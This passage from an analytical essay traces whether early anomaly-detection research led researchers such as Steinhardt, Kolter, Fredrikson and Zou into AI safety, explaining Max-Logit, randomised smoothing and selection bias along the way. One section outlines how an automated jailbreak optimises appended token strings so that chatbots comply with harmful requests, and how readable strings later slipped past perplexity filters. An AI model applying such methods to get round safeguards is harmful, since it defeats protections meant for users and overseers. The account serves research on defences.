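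The 2017 paper doesn't give a base rate for machine learning as a whole, because several of its authors already worked on safety full time. Ordinary image-recognition papers from the same years would make a better comparison, and probably very few of their authors founded safety organisations. The programme may therefore have sent more people into safety than typical research did, but far fewer than the 2017 paper did.

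### Steinhardt and Transluce

Several founders who worked close to the programme are missing from the seven papers. Of these, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's doctoral advisers, has the strongest connection to anomaly detection. In 2016, he and Percy Liang published a method for estimating a model's error rate in new conditions without labelled data, and Hendrycks and Gimpel cited it in their first detection paper.

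Steinhardt later worked on detectors directly. He co-wrote *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019). The paper moved from tiny images to high-resolution ones with hundreds of classes, and introduced a benchmark for anomaly segmentation, in which a model has to mark the part of an image that shows an unfamiliar object. Max-Logit, a detector based on the highest raw score, beat earlier methods on all the paper's large-scale tasks.

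Raw scores can help when many classes look alike. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives an image of a dog a raw score of 10 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for every other class. The softmax splits the probability between the two breeds, so the top probability is only 49%. An anomaly that scores 6.9 for one class and 0 for the other 999 has a top probability of 50%. MSP would therefore rate the anomaly as slightly more familiar than the dog, while Max-Logit would correctly rate the dog as more familiar.

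In 2024, Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds open tools for understanding AI systems. One of them, Docent, helps people search long records of what AI agents did and find unexpected behaviour. The aim resembles anomaly detection, but Docent uses language models to read the records rather than measuring how far an input lies from the training data. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* before he worked with Hendrycks, so research on detectors can't have brought him to AI safety.

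### The founders of Gray Swan

Gray Swan, the company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, grew mainly out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou launched the company publicly in 2024, and Hendrycks was also involved at the start. It tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks.

Kolter joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 and now directs its machine learning department. In 2019, he, Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld published an influential analysis of randomised smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has a network classify each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all noisy copies get that answer, where $p$ is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

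$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the standard bell curve lies. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$, measured as a distance over all the pixels together.

This guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that the input resembles the training data. A network that classifies a patch of random noise as an "8" might give the same answer for every image within the radius. Kolter later worked on distribution shift, and in 2022 he and colleagues showed that how often pairs of networks agree on unlabelled images can help predict their accuracy in new conditions. But this method predicts performance on a whole dataset and doesn't flag individual anomalies.

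Kolter also moved into safety oversight. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. He had also held posts at the software company C3.ai and at Bosch's AI research centre, so he had several routes to influence unrelated to the programme.

Fredrikson, also at Carnegie Mellon, came from computer security. In 2015, he and two colleagues showed that an attacker could use a face-recognition system's confidence scores to reconstruct a recognisable picture of a person in its training data. He came closest to detection in a 2021 paper with Klas Leino and Zifan Wang, which gave a classifier an extra output for any image so close to a boundary between classes that a small change could alter its label. This lets the classifier withhold a label, but an anomaly can lie far from every boundary and would then pass as an ordinary image.

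Apart from Hendrycks, Zou is the only founder of the company with a direct link to the detectors. He was not an author on an earlier version of the paper on larger-scale detection, but he was on the version that appeared at a conference in 2022, according to the reference list of *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023). He had also worked on MMLU. He then became a doctoral student of Kolter and Fredrikson.

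In 2023, the three of them and several colleagues published an automated attack on chatbots. A program adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It tries some of these, keeps the best and repeats. Strings found on open models also worked on some commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers couldn't see.

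Anomaly detection returned here as a defence. The strings often looked like gibberish, so other researchers proposed screening requests by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

The perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, and 5,000 if it gives every token 1 in 5,000. A filter can block a request with perplexity as high as 5,000. Attackers soon developed readable strings that such a filter would let through. Gray Swan's early defences used circuit breakers, which don't require the input to look strange.

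### The researchers who set the agenda

Amodei and Chris Olah, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, co-founded Anthropic, but neither became known for anomaly detectors. Christiano's later work was closer to the subject. He founded the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 proposed "mechanistic anomaly detection", a way to detect when a model has produced an answer for an unusual reason, even if the input looks normal. For instance, a security system might report that a diamond is safe because someone has tampered with the camera. The proposal revives the programme's goal for more capable systems, but it needs a way to explain a model's internal reasoning, which the detectors of 2016 to 2019 did not provide.

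### What the count can't show

The result depends heavily on which papers are included, because the numbers are so small that one person can double a percentage. Adding the 2022 version of the paper on larger-scale detection would bring in six new people, including Steinhardt and Zou, and raise the count from one founder among 27 authors to at least three among 33, or 9%. Dropping the Deep SVDD and likelihood-ratio papers would leave one founder among 11 authors, which is also 9%.

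Job descriptions also may not show what kind of research someone does. The label "AI safety" has become more common since 2016 and attracts more funding. A professor who calls the same research "reliable machine learning" would be in a different row of the table.

A larger problem is that people chose this research for themselves. Let $D = 1$ for someone who worked on anomaly detection and $D = 0$ for someone who didn't, and let $Y = 1$ if the person later worked on safety. $Y_1$ is what the person would do after working on anomaly detection, and $Y_0$ is what the same person would do otherwise. The difference between the two groups then has two parts:

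$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D{=}0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D{=}1]}_{\text{effect of the research}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid D{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid D{=}0]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

Anomaly researchers could go into AI safety more often than other researchers even if studying anomalies influenced none of them. Suppose 20 of 100 anomaly researchers were already worried about AI, compared with 4 of 100 other researchers, and that half of the worried people in each group went into safety and nobody else did. Then 10% of the anomaly researchers would end up in safety, compared with 2% of the others.

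The order of events suggests that much of the difference existed beforehand. By his own account, Hendrycks had chosen safety before he wrote about anomalies, and Steinhardt had already helped write its research agenda. Papers are a poor guide to who had such a commitment. Gimpel co-wrote a paper that gave AI safety as a motive, then worked on software that helps people write. Liang and two colleagues cited *Concrete Problems* in the introduction to their ODIN paper, but of the three only Li is known to have made safety her main subject. Lee and colleagues gave self-driving cars and secure authentication as uses for their detector, and an engineer could care about either without being interested in the wider risks of AI.

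Among the researchers whose later work is known, Mazeika and Li are the most likely to have been drawn into AI safety by anomaly detection. Li's case is more persuasive because her work moved step by step from unfamiliar images to unreliable language models, and she made that move without a job at an organisation Hendrycks had founded.
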